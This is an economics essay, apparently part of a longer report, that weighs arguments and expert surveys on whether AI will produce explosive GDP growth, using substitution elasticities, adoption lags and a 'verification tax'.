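The main argument against explosive growth is that cheap, plentiful AI makes whatever AI can't do more important. Suppose that AI makes half of all work unlimited and free, while the amount of other work stays the same. If both halves count equally in production, output rises to

new output / old output = 2^[σ / (1 − σ)]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work, and is below 1.

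| σ | New output / old output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 16 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, worth half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a model with a default elasticity of about 0.6, in which growth exceeds 30 per cent a year once AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Epoch AI considers the model's near-term results far too aggressive to be plausible.

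Much of the disagreement therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If office workers could take up the remaining jobs, output would rise further.

Jones and Tonetti add that the gain from automating a task comes after the switch from people to machines, as the machines keep improving. A firm normally switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. They find that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks involved. At that rate, moving tasks worth 10 per cent of costs to machines would add about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points a year to growth. That contribution shrinks as the automated tasks get cheaper and account for less of total costs. Coey (2026) reports in *Why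 Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that output in Jones and Tonetti's model is about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that signs of a growth explosion appear only after 2100.

Research also has bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgement, data, and computing power for training and experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. When its model allows for experiments getting larger as AI advances, extra labour can hardly make up for the shortage at all. This result depends heavily on whether the model includes that growth, so the data don't settle the question.

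Bottlenecks may also be temporary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios leave out much of this feedback. Even in their extreme case, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, a figure they describe as probably a lower bound.

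Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They still think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. In their view, explosive growth requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
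- People keep spending heavily on what AI makes, rather than on scarce land or human company.
- Buyers exist for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and sharply accelerates technical progress.

If each of the five conditions had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17 per cent. They are probably not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere. The chance of all five holding could therefore be higher.

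Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. Doubling an economy in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and expanding it tenfold takes 16.6 per cent. Over 10 to 15 years, the bottleneck arguments are more persuasive than the models of explosive growth, because so much of the economy still consists of physical work, buildings and services that people want from other people. The bottleneck arguments are much weaker over the whole century, since they depend on some important tasks staying hard to automate.

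### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast GDP growth, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

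| Median forecast of US GDP growth, % a year | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and slow progress a 39 per cent chance. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. AI has already reached or passed that level in software and mathematics, so 39 per cent now looks too high. But on the median figures, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would add only 0.8 percentage points to their forecast of growth before 2030.

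Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Karger and colleagues say he argues that experts disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, but in their own survey, most of the disagreement about long-run growth remained when respondents assumed the same level of AI. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for annual growth in 2045–49 ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

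More recent polls are less detailed. In a *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists, reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu in October 2026, 54 per cent expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports a 30 November poll in which macroeconomists expected growth to continue, with the next recession most likely in 2029 or later. They considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause, and such a collapse could cut GDP whether or not the technology works.

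### Delay and the date of the gain

The first lesson from electricity and computers is that useful technologies can take decades to raise measured productivity. This should change when forecasters expect AI's gains to arrive, but not how large they expect those gains to be eventually.

Suppose that AI will eventually raise output by 20 per cent, and that the gain in any year is 20 per cent times the share of the economy that has adopted it. Adoption follows a logistic curve, as in David's model of factory electrification:

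adoption in year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (t − m)))

Here m is the year in which adoption reaches one half.

| Year | Gain in output if m = 5, % | Gain in output if m = 15, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 18.5 |

With the same technology, the gain after ten years is twelve times larger if adoption starts early. This gap is wider than the one between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. If adoption spreads more slowly, at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the ten-year gain is still more than three times larger with early adoption (15.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent).

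An economist who saw a gain of 1.5 per cent in year 10 could not tell from that figure alone whether AI was worth 20 per cent and spreading late, or worth 1.6 per cent and already in use almost everywhere. Similarly, Korinek and colleagues accept that today's muted data fit both their modest and extreme scenarios, because nearly all the difference between the two appears after 2027. Economists can tell such cases apart by measuring how much of firms' output already depends on AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, which fits an early stage of adoption better than a late one.

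The evidence for some delay is good. Counting from Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting dates, factory motors and computers both took more than two decades to produce a surge in productivity. But two cases can't establish a standard lag, so there is almost no support for a forecast that simply adds 25 years to ChatGPT's release date.

Forecasters should not subtract a delay from a forecast that already includes one. When Karger and colleagues asked economists why they expected growth of only 2.5 per cent, the most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and the economists cited electrification, cars and personal computers. Lowering their forecast further because electricity spread slowly would count the same delay twice.

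### Missing output and welfare

Home appliances and free digital services both brought benefits that GDP left out. This lesson should change forecasts of AI's effect on welfare. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to save families many hours of paperwork should add the value of that time to the welfare forecast but not to the GDP forecast.

In some cases the GDP forecast should be lower, because free AI tools can replace services that people used to pay for. The task formula leaves this out because it counts only paid tasks and assumes they stay in the market. Korinek and colleagues also put no value on AI's use in the home.

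The distinction is very well supported, since it follows from the definition of GDP. The size of the adjustment is much less certain, because estimates of the consumer surplus from generative AI vary widely. A benefit excluded from GDP adds to growth only while the benefit is increasing, so its exclusion is a poor defence of a failed forecast of 10 per cent growth.

### Saved time, hours and jobs

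Most housewives did not gain leisure from their appliances, and Danish chatbot users mostly spent the time they saved on more work. Forecasters should therefore not assume that each hour AI saves will reduce work by an hour.

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, which uses an elasticity of 0.5, half of each gain in a worker's speed goes into doing more of the same task, so the hours spent on it fall by only about half as much as they otherwise would.

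AI's effect on jobs also depends on how fast the change comes. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8 per cent higher by 2030 and employment in office, sales, professional and management jobs is 4 per cent lower. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed, because people lose their jobs faster than they can move into different kinds of work. In the paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson writes that past general purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the displaced workers. He adds that a rise of 5 to 10 points a year might be too fast for the economy to do the same.

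Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. They attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Even people inside the same firms disagree about the next few years. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment slightly, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent over three years.

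The history of household electrification is a good reason to lower forecasts of how much leisure AI will create, but it is weak evidence for any particular forecast of jobs, because housewives had no employer who could hire or dismiss them.

### Complementary changes and the size of the gain

Electric motors did little for factories that kept their old shafts and buildings. For AI, this lesson applies to how often AI is worth using and how much it saves, the second and third inputs of the task formula.

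Suppose, with invented figures, that a third of firms redesign their work around AI and save 40 per cent of labour costs on the tasks it affects, while the rest only give their staff a chatbot and save 10 per cent. The average saving is then 20 per cent, and Aghion and Bunel's ten-year gain falls from 6.8 to 3.4 per cent. If the other firms later redesign their work too, the gain would still reach 6.8 per cent, but later than forecast. Otherwise it would stay at about 3.4 per cent.

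Forecasts already allow AI's effect on productivity to vary with conditions in each country. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth a year for countries such as the United States and Britain. It gives 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan, where adoption is likely to be slower and less output comes from industries such as finance and IT. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation* describes a forecast based on investment in software, data and other intangible capital, which gives up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

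Evidence from both factories and computers strongly supports the direction of this adjustment, but its size is a guess, because economists still can't say how much of the 1920s surge came from reorganised factories. The lesson can also raise a forecast, because the task formula leaves out new products and new ways of working such as the assembly line.

### Why history may mislead

AI differs from electricity and early computers in ways that could shorten the delay before it raises productivity. It runs on devices people already own, and it improves as much in months as electric motors did in decades. The best systems of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

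The most important difference from electrification may be that AI can help with the reorganisation itself. An AI agent can map a company's procedures, connect its software, write the training material and test a new way of working. If reorganisation was the slow part of electrification, and AI can do much of it, the delays in electrification are a poor guide to how soon AI will raise productivity.

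Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that a new bottleneck will take the place of the old one. A spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably and a search engine finds documents that exist. AI produces finished-looking work that may contain plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls this cost the "verification tax":

net time saved = time saved producing the work − time spent checking it

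If AI cuts seven hours of writing from a ten-hour report but adds four hours of checking, it saves three hours. Frey cites a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, that contained citations invented by AI. The opposing lawyers found them before the firm did. He also warns that firms that hire fewer beginners will later be short of people who know enough to check the work.

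Some of Frey's evidence is already old. He relies on a trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI, but it tested tools from early 2025, and later studies of programmers found large increases in the amount of code produced. Checking is also getting easier where a machine can do it. A computer can test whether software runs or whether each step of a formal proof is valid, and AI can review the work of other AI systems. Demirer and colleagues' finding that most of the extra code never reaches a release is better evidence for Frey's argument, because it comes from newer tools and is consistent with a shortage of human effort at the later stages.

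Frey's argument is strongest where someone is legally responsible for the result. A hospital or bank may need a person to approve a decision even if AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Regulators, insurers and courts also change their rules much more slowly than companies release models. Customers and managers need time to learn when they can trust an AI system, particularly one that can move money or delete records without human approval.

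Physical capital also takes time to build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that economists expect power plants, data centres and robot factories to take many years to build. Companies are spending heavily to speed this up. Econbrowser cites plans by the largest cloud-computing companies to invest $500 billion more than in 2026, though it questions whether financial markets will keep funding them. Software can't shorten the time concrete takes to set, and most work in construction, care and transport still needs people or robots that have not yet been built.

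These limits are good reasons to expect delays to vary by type of work. Software firms and research laboratories can use better AI within weeks, while hospitals, courts and building sites may take many years. A single adoption date for the whole economy, as in the worked example, hides most of that variation. Forecasters would do better to estimate dates for each industry and add up the results.

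### Slow GDP growth and the risks of AI

GDP measures what people and firms produce with AI, so it is a poor measure of what AI can do. As Anton Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), AI that can do amazing things has no economic effect if nobody uses it. In the late-adoption case above, AI raises output by only 0.1 per cent after five years, even though the technology could raise it by 20 per cent.

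The most dangerous uses of AI may need hardly any adoption. One group of criminals with a capable model can attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital doesn't use AI yet. Automated AI research would at first happen inside a few companies. If those companies produced 0.1 per cent of GDP, doubling their output would raise GDP by only 0.1 per cent, however much more powerful their next models became.

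Forecasts of capabilities and risks need direct evidence, such as tests of what models can do, records of incidents and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. A government that waited for productivity statistics before preparing for powerful AI could be decades late if AI spread as slowly as electric motors did.
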